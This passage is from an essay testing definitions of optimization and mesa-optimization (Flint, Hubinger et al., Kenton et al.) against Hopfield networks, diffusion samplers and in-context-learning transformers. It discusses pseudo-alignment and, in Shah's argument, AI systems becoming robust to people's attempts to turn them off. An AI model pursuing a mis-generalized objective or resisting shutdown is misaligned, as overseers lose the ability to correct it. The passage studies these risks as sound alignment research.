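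The third way is to use information that the system already has. If the device had recorded the damage as it happened, it could use that record to flip the same 112 neurons back without producing heat or using more memory. The record and the damage were two copies of the same information, and the repair erases one of them.

These accounts help decide whether to count the dummy variables. If the million extra variables exist only in someone's description, resetting them takes no physical work, and there is no reason to count them. If they are real memory cells that held random values, clearing them does take physical work, and the million bits measure a real change.

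Still, the physical resources a system uses do not measure its skill. Daniel C proposes measuring narrowing with algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that produces a state. This does not depend on an observer's beliefs, though the choice of computer has a small effect. A random stored pattern of 1,000 values has an algorithmic entropy of about 1,000 bits, the same as a random starting state, so by this measure a Hopfield network does almost no narrowing when it recalls the pattern. If the shortest program can also use the network's weights as input, the pattern takes only a few bits, and the narrowing is again nearly 1,000 bits. A cleared memory has almost no algorithmic entropy with or without the weights, so the loop that clears memory still gets the highest score.

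## Whether the convergence is learned optimization

Flint's definition is based on how a system behaves when it is started in different states and disturbed. The term learned optimization comes from a definition based on a system's internal workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

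Mesa-optimization, or learned optimization, occurs when a training algorithm produces a model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. The training algorithm selects models by a base objective that people specify. The model selects its outputs by a mesa-objective, which it learns in training and which may differ from the base objective.

Both definitions exclude the bottle cap, Flint's because nothing returns an escaped molecule to the bottle and Hubinger's because the cap runs no search. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system, whereas Hubinger and colleagues think that most organisms, including plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called his definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's essay among the alternatives.

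### The definition applied to four systems

| System | Search | Objective inside the system | What training supplies | Who wrote the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | Sets one neuron at a time to the value with lower energy | Implicit in the weights | Nothing, since a formula sets the weights | People |
| Energy-based model with a gradient sampler | Follows the slope of the energy, with added noise | Yes, the network outputs the energy | The energy function | People |
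| Standard diffusion sampler | Moves towards the network's estimate of the clean image | No single one, since the landscape changes with the noise level | The estimate, which gives the score | People |
| Equilibrium Matching | Descends on one fixed landscape | Approximate, or explicit in one variant | The direction of descent | People |

These systems could still be optimizers even though none of them lists alternatives and compares them. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights, and gradient descent does this by adjusting a single set of weights to lower the loss. A sampler that adjusts a single image to lower its energy is doing the same kind of search. A Hopfield network also makes a small comparison at each step, because the sign of the signal to a neuron shows which of its two values gives the lower energy.

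The requirement of searching for high scores, which here means low energy, is harder to meet. A Hopfield network stops at a nearby minimum, even if a much lower one exists. Langevin dynamics with the correct amount of noise does not seek the minimum, and its typical samples have much higher energy. The sampler comes closer to searching for low energy when it uses much less noise than the formula requires, as in the recent ImageNet model.

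Of the three systems, the energy-based model most clearly contains an objective, because its network outputs a score for any image. It is unclear how strictly to apply the requirement that the objective be explicit. Some alignment researchers have objected that it would exclude people, since presumably no part of the brain encodes an explicit objective function. Yet Hubinger and colleagues use the human brain as an example of a mesa-optimizer that evolution produced.

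### Whether Stable Diffusion has a utility function

Diffusion samplers fit the clause about objectives least well, and a LessWrong discussion shows why. One commenter claimed that Stable Diffusion has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that the system acts to maximize. The commenter argued that because the network models the gradient of the log probability density, the log density could serve as the utility, with images as the outcomes and denoising steps as the actions.

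Another commenter replied that the sampler does not produce images by maximizing the density. A search for the maximum would return at best the single most typical image, and at worst an adversarial example, an input that scores high only because of the network's errors. The same commenter added that many things have a utility function in the loose sense that people can usefully describe them as having consistent preferences, but doubted that this description would help with aligning Stable Diffusion. The first commenter then withdrew the claim.

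The reply was right, and later work supports it, since researchers who searched for probable images got cartoons and blurry photographs. Suppose the model gives image A a probability of 75% and image B a probability of 25%. A system that maximized the log density would always return A, but an exact sampler returns B in a quarter of its runs. No other utility function would explain the sampler's behavior, because a maximizer that preferred one image would always return it, and an indifferent one would have no reason to return A 75% of the time.

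One can still describe the sampler as maximizing a quantity that depends on all the runs together, namely the average log probability of the outputs plus their entropy, which measures how varied they are. This sum is 0 for the exact sampler, which returns A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and lower for any other mixture of the two. A system that always returns A gets −0.29. But the sum scores a whole distribution, not options that a single run could search through, so it does not satisfy Hubinger's definition.

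The withdrawal does not affect the interpretation of sampling as descent on the distance to the data manifold. This distance is an objective for single images, and the length of the gap between the state and the network's estimate approximates it. However, the standard sampler does not use this length to choose between images.

### Loops that people wrote

In all four systems, people wrote the loop that moves the state. In a discussion of Bayes nets, a different kind of model, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the question of whether this matters. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with numbers that specify how the probability of each depends on the variables that influence it. To find the probable causes of an observation, a program passes tables of numbers between neighbouring variables until the probabilities settle.

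Byrnes noted that this message passing is arguably an optimization algorithm. He asked whether a learned Bayes net would then count as a mesa-optimizer, "given that the message-passing algorithm was presumably written by humans". The reply was that the Bayes net was only meant to make the thinking concrete, which left his question unanswered. The same question applies to an energy-based model, which also runs a human-written procedure on learned parameters.

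The 2019 paper suggests that the convergence is not learned optimization. Mesa-optimization requires the training algorithm to find a model that is itself an optimizer, because optimization helps with the task. Training an energy-based model finds an energy function, which the developers had already decided to minimize by descent. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar system called TreeQN, a game-playing agent that searches a tree of possible futures in its own learned representation. They call it an optimizer "by design" and mention it only to illustrate what a network might learn to do without being designed to.

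The distinction matters in practice because a sampler's developers know where the search happens, how many steps it takes and how to stop it. If training had produced a search inside the network, they would first have to discover that it was there.

A forum exchange about an image classifier raised another reason to think the convergence is not learned optimization. The program classified a handwritten digit by fitting ten generative models to the image, one for each digit, and choosing the digit whose model fitted best. One commenter presented this as mesa-optimization. Another disagreed, partly because the program ran ten separate optimizations per image and partly because each one optimized how well the image fitted a single digit, while training was meant to produce correct labels. An energy-based model is closer to mesa-optimization because it has one energy function, and both training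 and sampling are meant to produce realistic images.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that optimization may occur when nobody intended it, and that it may pursue the wrong objective. The hand-written loop, however, removes only the first danger, because the developers of a sampler intend the optimization but do not choose the objective it ends up with. The energy-based models of flowers, for example, had their lowest energies at oversaturated images, which the sampler reached only when it ran longer than in training. This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, in which a mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data and departs from it elsewhere.

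The sampling loop also contains very little of what determines the result. The same few lines of code will produce flowers or faces, depending on the energy function. In models that learn from their own samples, the loop and the energy function are not independent, because the length of the sampling run affects how steep the learned energy becomes. The two are more separate in a diffusion model, because training never runs the sampler.

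A commenter on Flint's essay imagined a larger version of this arrangement, in which a separate hand-written program carries out tasks by consulting a giant model trained on real-world data. The commenter thought the combination could be a general AI even though neither part optimized anything alone. Another participant agreed that the combination would not fit the 2019 definition, and disliked the definition for that reason.

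The narrow answer fits the paper better, but it is a poor guide to risk. A program that used a hand-written tree search to find plans with a high learned score would not be a mesa-optimizer, but it could still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. An energy-based model with little noise is best described as a hand-designed optimizer with a learned objective. A standard diffusion sampler has a weaker claim to being an optimizer, because it does not clearly meet the definition's objective clause, and this would be true even if training had also produced the sampling loop.

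### Transformers that learn the algorithm

In small transformers, by contrast, training appears to produce the search procedure itself. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item is a list of numbers s, and the next is W·s plus a little noise, where W is a matrix. Each sequence used a new random W, so a network had to infer W from the items it had already seen instead of memorizing one matrix.

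The standard method is least squares, which looks for the matrix Φ that minimizes

L(Φ) = ½ Σ |sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ|², summed over the earlier items in the sequence.

One step of gradient descent from Φ = 0, with step size η, predicts that the item after the current one, s, will be

η Σ sₖ₊₁ (sₖ·s).

Each earlier item contributes the item that followed it, weighted by how similar the earlier item is to the current one. A single attention layer without the softmax can compute the sum of these contributions exactly. For example, if the items are single numbers and the sequence so far is 1, −1, 1, the sum is (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −2. Multiplying by η = 0.5 gives a prediction of −1, which continues the pattern.

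This construction shows that a transformer could run gradient descent, and the experiments tested whether trained transformers do. After training, a network with one attention layer of this kind had almost the same weights as the construction, and the formula fitted its outputs perfectly with a suitable step size and starting matrix. In deeper networks of the same type, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 trained parameters with almost no loss of accuracy.

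Standard transformers, with the softmax and other components, gave similar results. As the sequence grew longer, the prediction error of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it does for three and seven steps of a more elaborate least-squares algorithm, which von Oswald and colleagues had tuned to predict well, not to imitate the networks. They could also read the next item out of the networks' internal values more accurately at each deeper layer, as expected if the layers were improving a prediction step by step.

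A rival explanation is that transformers work as memories, finding the earlier items most similar to the current one and returning what followed them. The formula for this, Σ sₖ₊₁ · softmax(β sₖ·s), is the update rule of a dense associative memory, except that it returns the successors of the stored items instead of the items themselves. Its errors grow quickly as the items get longer, while least squares is hardly affected. When the items were long enough, linear layers could replace the softmax layers after the first in the trained transformers with little loss, which favours least squares. The first layer does behave like a memory lookup, copying the previous item next to the current one, which gives the later layers the pairs they need.

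The same networks could also use the learned procedure to solve regression problems, which they weren't trained on, from examples in their input, though imperfectly. Because they paired every item with the next, they also linked each answer to the unrelated question after it. This made their errors rise briefly before falling, which also happens in large language models.

People chose the type of layer in these networks but wrote neither the objective nor the steps. Training found weights that made the layers act as steps of an algorithm. The algorithm searches over possible matrices, and its objective is the prediction error on the sequence so far, so it fits Hubinger's definition well. The fit is weakest on the word "explicitly", because the layers compute the effect of the objective's gradient and never the objective itself. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a toy model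 in which mesa-optimization occurs, and say more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

Later theory supports the finding in a narrow case. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the data satisfy a certain condition. The network recovers the true distribution only if the data satisfy a stronger condition.

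The evidence from real language models is less favourable. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared putting examples in the input of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with using them for gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. Their result neither rules out nor supports the possibility that a language model runs some internal optimization on a smaller problem.

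People can also build the optimization into the network by design, as in TreeQN. von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the least-squares problem exactly, and a network with one ordinary layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers. *MesaNet* (2025) used such layers in language models, which scored within a few points of a standard transformer on most benchmarks.

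### Hopfield networks that learn from their own attractors

A Hopfield network can also become a better optimizer by learning, though in a different way from the transformers. Since the 1980s, people have used these networks to solve problems as well as to store memories. In problem solving, the weights represent constraints, such as "these two neurons should agree", and a low-energy state violates few of them. Hard problems have many local minima, and the network usually stops in a poor one.

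Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, point out that using a Hopfield network as a memory conflicts with using it as an optimizer. A good memory has many attractors and returns the one nearest to the starting state, whereas a good optimizer reaches the lowest-energy state from every start and so would recall the same pattern whatever the cue.

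Their procedure combines the two uses in one network and repeats three steps:

1. Put the neurons in a random state.
2. Let the network settle into an attractor.
3. Change every weight slightly by Hebb's rule, adding δsᵢsⱼ to the weight between neurons i and j, where δ is a small learning rate.

The network thus stores its own attractors as memories, which changes its energy function, so the researchers measure each settled state's energy with the original weights. After enough repetitions, the network has only one attractor and its negative, and it reaches one of them from any start. That state has very low energy under the original weights, sometimes the lowest possible.

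One test problem had 100 neurons in 20 groups of five. The weights were 1 within a group and a smaller positive number p between groups. The neurons in a group quickly settle into the same state, but for small p the groups settle almost independently of each other, which gives about a million (2²⁰) local minima. The energy is lowest only when all the neurons are in the same state. For intermediate values of p, the ordinary network took about 100 times as long as the learning network to first reach a lowest-energy state.

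An ordinary network would have had only about a 1% chance of reaching the best state even once in the time the learning network needed, so learning must have enlarged the basin of that state before the learning network first visited it. Watson and colleagues consider this the difference between a memory and an optimization process, since a memory can only recall good solutions it has already seen.

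The network can learn to reach a state in which no earlier run ended, because it learns about pairs of neurons rather than whole states. Suppose that two groups agree in 55% of runs. Over 1,000 runs, agreements will outnumber disagreements by about 100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the weights between the groups will almost certainly strengthen. Once all the pairs favour agreement, the network can easily reach the state in which all groups agree. In an associative memory this state would be a spurious attractor, but here it is the best solution.

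By the same arithmetic, the method fails when p is very small. If two groups agree in only 51% of runs, the expected surplus after 1,000 runs is 20, less than the random variation. The network then needs far more runs and a lower learning rate, and its advantage disappears. The learning rate also mattered in another problem, where the neurons formed a ring with stronger connections between neighbours. A rate of 0.00003 led to the best state, but 0.00006 fixed the network in a worse one. Watson and colleagues do not present the method as a general-purpose optimizer.

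Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, applied the method to problems equivalent to graph colouring and the division of tasks. Others have extended it since:

- *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* adapts it to neurons with graded values.
- *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights* (2022) and *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) deal with larger networks and with logic puzzles that ask which statements must be true to satisfy a formula.
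- *Unsupervised Learning Facilitates Neural Coordination Across the Functional Clusters* uses the wiring of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Some parts of it reached energies that had not occurred in 1,000 runs without learning, but one settled on a good energy that it had already reached.
- *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) again finds that the network converges on a single lower-energy attractor only if the learning rate is well chosen.

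In Flint's terms, learning shrinks the target set from about a million states to two and expands its basin to the whole state space. Under Hubinger's definition, the case is mixed. People wrote the original problem and the cycle of restarting, settling and learning, so the network learned neither the objective nor the outer search. It learned an energy landscape on which its simple descent works better. Once the learned changes have merged with the weights, the network no longer stores the original objective separately, so the researchers need a copy of the old weights to check the results.

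*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* uses this difference to separate ordinary Hopfield networks from agents. It argues that settling into a local optimum implies no agency, but that a network may begin to count as an agent when it changes its own connections and finds better solutions. This is close to Kosoy's view that agency is roughly optimization plus learning.

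### Solvers that need only one step

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Flint's definition requires a system to move over time from outside the target set to inside it, while some programs optimize without such movement. His example is a program that differentiates a function with a single minimum and solves for where the slope is zero. Given 3x² − 12x + 7, it would compute the slope, 6x − 12, and return x = 2. The √2 program does the same kind of job in many passes, and it seems odd to call only that slower program an optimizing system.

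In a later discussion, a defender of Flint's definition took the state to be the contents of the memory cell that will hold the answer. That cell can start with any number and always ends with the right one. A critic replied that every program that prints an answer would then be an optimizer. The defender accepted this, which left the critic without an explanation of why Wentworth's solver optimizes more than a random program does. The mesa-layer is a real example of such a solver, since it finds in one step the least-squares answer that ordinary transformers approach over many layers. It is also hard to classify under Hubinger's definition, because it has an objective but does not search.

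Diffusion models allow a direct test, because developers can train a second network to reproduce a whole sampling run in one step, a method called distillation. In 2023, Yang Song and colleagues trained networks called consistency models to map any point on a deterministic run directly to the image at its end. The best of these had an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 with a single step.

For the two-point training set, a perfect one-step distilled copy of the deterministic sampler returns the sign of its input, +1 or −1. For the data with a wide and a narrow direction, the copy needs only two multiplications, one for each direction. In both examples the original and the copy return the same output for every start, so any measure that compares only starts and ends gives them the same score.

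Wentworth's objection is weaker for a distilled sampler than for his own example, an equation solver. The solver takes a function and returns a number, so its input and output belong to different state spaces. A distilled sampler takes one image-sized list of numbers and returns another, so its single step moves a state from a broad set to a small one. The sampler also does not maximize anything obvious. Excluding the equation solver seems wrong because the solver finds the best value of x, but the distilled sampler returns a typical image rather than the most probable one.

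Changing the starting noise has the same effect on the distilled sampler and the original, but only the original can be disturbed halfway through a run, because the distilled model has no intermediate images. If someone damages the distilled model's output, the damage remains unless a person or a program calls the network again. With an added loop that repeatedly puts noise on the current image and passes it through the one-step network, the system will again correct many disturbances. The network's weights are identical with and without the loop, so this recovery belongs to the combined system and not to the network alone.

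## Whether the definition includes too much

A standard diffusion sampler barely counts as an optimizer under the search-based definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because it has no clear objective for single images. Flint's definition can admit it anyway. A critic could turn this difference into an argument against Flint:

1. Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers satisfy his definition.
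2. They are not optimizers in the sense that matters for agency or for the risks of AI.
3. A good definition of optimization would exclude them.

Only some of these systems satisfy the definition. A Hopfield network does if it stores few enough patterns. Energy-based models trained only from 100-step runs drift away from real photographs. A diffusion sampler returns to the data manifold after one push during a run, but a long series of weak pushes drives it away. The definition therefore distinguishes between systems whose outputs look equally good. Still, a Hopfield network that stores few patterns clearly satisfies it, and the critic needs only one such case.

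### The black hole in the galaxy

*The ground of optimization* presents optimizing systems as a wider class than agents, so Flint can agree that memory networks are not agents and still hold that a good definition would include them. In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a harder example, which he credited to Ramana Kumar. If someone adds a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, is the galaxy now optimizing for a really big black hole there?

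Flint answered that a black hole meets his definition, as would a large planet near several smaller ones if it eventually swallowed them. He compared these cases to a ball rolling down a hill, and added that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles in its path. For this reason, he wrote, "my definition isn't yet a very good definition of what agency is".

This reply answers anyone who reads the definition as an account of agency, but it is less convincing given Flint's case for the essay's importance. He describes optimizing systems as a class of intelligent systems that deserve study because they could reshape the world. A black hole can reshape a galaxy, but it isn't an intelligent system. One reader pointed out that if every optimizing system were an AI system, as Flint's diagram of the classes implies, then thermostats would be AI systems too. More accurately, the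 classes overlap, and many optimizing systems are not AI systems. The image samplers belong to both classes, so they are the kind of example Kosoy asked for, though nobody would call them dangerous on their own.

Flint's other reply is that optimization comes in degrees, so including weak cases does little harm. A ball in a valley optimizes weakly and a capable robot strongly. But the degree depends on robustness, and one system can be more robust than another to some disturbances and less robust to others. Another reader compared an AI agent with a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Removing a speck of metal does not stop the bar from conducting heat, while removing an equally small piece of the agent's computer might disable it. A Hopfield network can likewise lose many of its connections and still recall its patterns. The agent, however, copes better than the bar or the network with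 obstacles in its surroundings.

To rank the agent higher, we would have to decide which disturbances count for more. Ngo thought this was a deep problem. Flicking a switch is a tiny disturbance, but it can turn a very powerful AI into an inert box. He argued that we can measure the size of disturbances in an interesting way only if we already know which parts of the system do the optimizing, but Flint's definition was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

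Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same property to explain why the definition is relevant to risk. He argued that people will apply AI systems to increasingly valuable tasks, and that the systems will become robust to more disturbances, which may eventually include people's attempts to turn them off. In this argument, the danger comes from robustness, whether or not the system is an agent.

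The three families have none of this kind of robustness. A sampler can repair damaged pixels, but if someone stops the program, nothing in the image or the energy function will restart it. The only disturbances the experiments tested were changes to numbers inside the computer. The critic is right that these systems, taken alone, matter little for risk, because their robustness covers the wrong dimensions. Flint's measures can be used to show this.

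### Networks with beliefs

Some theorists would say that attractor networks have something to do with agency. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (Spisak, 2025) derives such networks from a theory, popular in parts of neuroscience, that systems that persist act as if they were minimizing their surprise at what they sense. In this account, the attractors encode prior beliefs, and settling into one combines those beliefs with incoming data. Learning adjusts the connections to reduce surprise in the long run. It also tends to produce nearly orthogonal attractors, whose overlaps are close to zero, like the overlap of patterns A and B in the eight-neuron network.

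These systems can be described quite well as performing inference. For example, the best possible denoiser outputs a weighted average of clean images, which is a textbook case of updating on evidence. But inference alone doesn't make a system an agent, because an agent has to act on something.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) shows that this sort of interpretation may require little. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the whole situation. The paper treats a machine as an agent if we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs within such a problem. Even a machine with no outputs can qualify. In that case, its internal state influences hidden variables in the interpretation, although it can't influence its real environment. Defending attractor networks as agents on these grounds avoids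 the critic's argument, but the resulting class may be even wider than Flint's.

### Optimization plus learning

Kosoy's proposal is much narrower. In her account, an agent can steer "an entire class of universes" towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She finds the same idea in reinforcement learning theory, where a system learns from rewards, and in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence.

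Two rooms have two levers each. In one room the left lever releases food, and in the other the right lever does. A device that always pulls the left lever succeeds every time in the first room and never in the second. A device that switches levers after a failure fails at most once in either room. Only the second device learns in Kosoy's sense.

She argues that leaving this out makes the concept useless for thinking about AI risk. A theory of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for a higher temperature. It would also include vacuum collapse, a hypothetical disaster in which a particle accelerator creates a bubble of lower-energy space that expands without limit. These risks need very different solutions from AI risk.

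This is a good reason not to use Flint's definition to mark out AI risk, but a weaker reason to reject the definition altogether, since Flint also uses it in a way that doesn't require learning. He treats life on Earth as an optimizing system and describes an existential catastrophe as the moment when it leaves its basin of attraction. Pandemics and warming fit this account as disturbances that might push life out of the basin. Bacteria are also an awkward example for Kosoy, because bacterial populations evolve resistance to drugs that are new to them, which is arguably learning in an unknown environment.

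Her second complaint is that agents usually have preferences over many outcomes, so it is unnatural to divide states sharply into target and non-target. Ngo gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and has no state in which to stop. Flint agreed that his definition cannot handle a goal that has a direction but no destination. But he feared that replacing the target set with a ranking of states would make every system count as optimizing, because some ranking will always fit what a system does.

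None of the three families learns in Kosoy's sense while it runs. A Hopfield network starts without a label for the pattern to restore, and a noise-blind diffusion model has to infer the noise level from the image, but in both cases only the starting state is unknown, and the rules for updating it stay the same. The small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied come closer because they must infer a new rule for each sequence, but they only predict and don't steer anything. The Hopfield networks of Watson and colleagues both learn and steer to some extent, since they adjust their weights based on their own runs and then reach better states. But they do this for one problem at a time, and the learned weights would not carry over to an unrelated one.

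### Generality across tasks

In a comment on the essay, Shah proposes a way to build agency-like concepts on Flint's definition. A task is an environment together with a target set. A program solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target set. The program's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how well it withstands disturbances. The program's generality depends on how many tasks it can solve and how well it solves them.

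A black hole has little generality on this measure. It gathers matter in almost any galaxy, but the target is always the same. A Hopfield network can restore each of its stored patterns, which gives it many tasks, but they are very similar. A text-to-image diffusion model has a separate task for every prompt, and these vary more, although each ends in an array of pixels. A household robot that could cook, clean and carry things would score far higher than any of them.

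One difficulty with the measure, which Flint pointed out, is that a robot needs some information about its goal, such as coordinates in a memory cell, so strictly speaking we add a slightly different program for each task. He suggested treating the general part as a function that takes a goal and returns a program. By that standard, a Hopfield network's update rule is very general, because with suitable weights the same few lines of code recall memories, colour graphs and solve logic puzzles. But most of the effort then goes into working out the weights, which somebody has to do for each problem. Shah preferred to let each task come with its own specification, which avoids giving the update rule credit for weights that people worked out.

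Shah also limits the measure to "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and excludes tasks such as arranging air molecules in one particular way. Without this restriction, almost any program would solve some task. But another reader objected that whether a set of states seems natural depends on what the observer has seen before, so the definition depends largely on what counts as "interesting".

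He himself also pointed out that an accounting program and its user together form an optimizing system whose target is correct accounts, even though the user does most of the steering. To address this, he suggested requiring the combined system to withstand changes in the user's behaviour. An image generator does badly under this requirement. A user who wants a picture of a particular street can keep changing the prompt until the result is right. If someone typing random prompts takes over, the sampler still produces realistic images, but they no longer show that street.

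### Changing the target with a small change

Flint himself suggested that retargetability might bring us closer to agency. If a small physical change can give a system a new target and leave it just as robust, we can move between basins of attraction and look for a target that matches our goals.

Requiring retargetability would exclude the black hole, the ball and an ordinary Hopfield network, where replacing one stored pattern alters about half the weights. It would admit an energy-based model that takes a class label and a diffusion model that takes a prompt. But it would also admit a thermostat, since turning the dial changes the target temperature, and Flint's √2 program, which needs only a different constant. So retargetability does not correspond to agency in simple systems.

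Retargetability may also be too strict a test of agency. A commenter discussing duality imagined an AI system that survives the loss of a server, corrupted data on a disk and even minor bugs in its own code. We would still call that system the engine of optimization, although it is not fragile in the way that Flint's robot is. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI. The example seems to count against retargetability too, because if such a system stored its goal in many places and corrected errors in the copies, no small change would redirect it. It would then count as less of an agent than a retargetable robot, although most safety researchers would find it more worrying.

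### Planning towards a goal

Ngo preferred to define optimizers by the computation they perform rather than by their outcomes. He first proposed that a system is an optimizer if it uses abstraction to plan towards some goal. He noted that this excludes evolution, so he thought the criterion probably needed to be broader. He accepted a rough definition for now because he considered it better to be "vaguely right than precisely wrong".

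All three families fail this criterion. Each update depends only on the current state, and none of these systems represents a sequence of possible actions and their outcomes. The criterion also excludes black holes, thermostats and warming climates, so it comes closer than Flint's definition to most people's sense of which systems are agents.

The drawback of requiring planning is that someone has to look inside the system and recognize planning. Flint's test needs only different starting states and some well-chosen disturbances. Von Oswald and colleagues identified an algorithm inside trained networks, but they worked with small networks and artificial sequences.

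There is also a case for keeping the word optimization broad. *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which search a space of options for high-scoring ones, from control processes such as a thermostat's. It regards the two as very different but does not reserve the word for either, and it criticizes the 2019 definition of Hubinger and colleagues for covering only selection. The samplers have features of both. Like a controller, they update a single state and keep no alternatives. But that state is a list of numbers in memory, so a program can reset it and run again any number of times, which a device acting on the physical world usually cannot do.

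### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers the most precise alternative. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

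Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If someone changes the cheese's placement so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left.

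The test has to allow the mouse time to learn, because a single surprise, such as one slip on the ice, gives it no chance to change its habits. Kenton and colleagues change the rules of the situation and compare the mouse's settled behaviour before and after. They also check that the behaviour changes for the right reason, by cutting the action off from its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, a mouse that was only after cheese would stop responding to the cheese's location. The same method separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about position only as a means.

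Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but say it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. They doubt that retargetability can settle this, because changing almost any variable in a system will change its outcomes.

Their test gives two answers for many machines, depending on whether one includes the process that made them. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training stops, but the training process is. The authors consider this an insight, not a defect, because simple agents often get most of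 their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The paper does not discuss the three families, but we can apply its test to them. Suppose the eight-neuron network is in pattern A and a fault makes neuron 1 store the opposite of every value the network writes to it. The signal to neuron 1 is +6, so the network writes +1 and the neuron stores −1. The signal is still +6 at the next update, so the error repeats. The network repairs a flipped neuron in one update but never adapts to a reversed connection between its action and the result. Hebb's rule computes the weights from the patterns and ignores what the updates do, so an engineer would have to notice the fault and make a change.

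In an energy-based model that trains on its own samples, by contrast, training compensates for shorter runs by making the energy steeper. Suppose the state is one number, x, the energy is θx, and a run of total length s starts at zero and ends at −sθ. The training gradient for θ is the average of the data, m, minus the average endpoint of the runs, −sθ. Training therefore stops at θ = −m/s, where the runs end exactly at m. With m = 10, the slope θ is −2 for a run length of 5 and −0.1 for a run length of 100.

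Nijkamp and colleagues saw the same compensation in image models. It seems to happen because the steps move the image, since otherwise their number could make no difference to training. But if a fault reversed every step in the toy model, the runs would end at +sθ, and training would push θ away from the value that produces the data. So the model and its training process together adapt to a change in how far the steps go, but not to a change in their direction.

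A diffusion model fails even with its training process included, if we take the sampler's steps as the actions. Training never runs the sampler, so someone could reverse every update in the sampling loop, retrain the network from the beginning and get the same network. Any adaptation to the reversal would have to come from the developers.

The result changes if we take the network's estimates as the actions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning system in which a component called the critic only predicts reward and is scored on its accuracy. Their method classifies the critic as an agent. A denoiser in training is similar, since scoring its estimates differently would change them. By this reasoning, nearly every network that learns to predict something is an agent together with its training process, and a definition meant to be stricter than Flint's becomes very inclusive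 again.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Their proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which no real network does. The method also cannot tell apart two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that helps that person.

Kosoy's requirement of learning, Ngo's requirement of planning, and the causal test on the finished system all exclude every system in the table. The other proposals divide them as follows.

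| System | Range of tasks | Small change gives a new target | Causal test, with whatever made the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole in a galaxy | One target in many galaxies | No | Fails |
| Thermostat | One target per setting | Yes | Passes, through its designers |
| Hopfield network | One target per stored pattern | No | Passes only through an engineer |
| Energy-based model trained on its own samples | One target per class of image | Yes, with class labels | Passes for the length of a run |
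| Text-to-image diffusion sampler | One target per prompt | Yes | Passes only through its developers |

### A robot that plans by removing noise

Diffusion samplers can control robots as well as generate images, and those that control robots are harder to dismiss as agents because they affect things outside the computer. Roboticists train diffusion models on recorded sequences of motor commands instead of images. To generate a movement, the robot's computer starts from random commands and removes the noise step by step until the commands are smooth. The network also receives a camera image, so that the movement suits the scene. The robot typically carries out the beginning of the movement, takes another image and generates a new movement.

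This robot has two loops. The denoising loop runs inside the computer and converges on realistic movements. The control loop runs through the physical world and, if it succeeds, converges on a state in which the robot has done its job.

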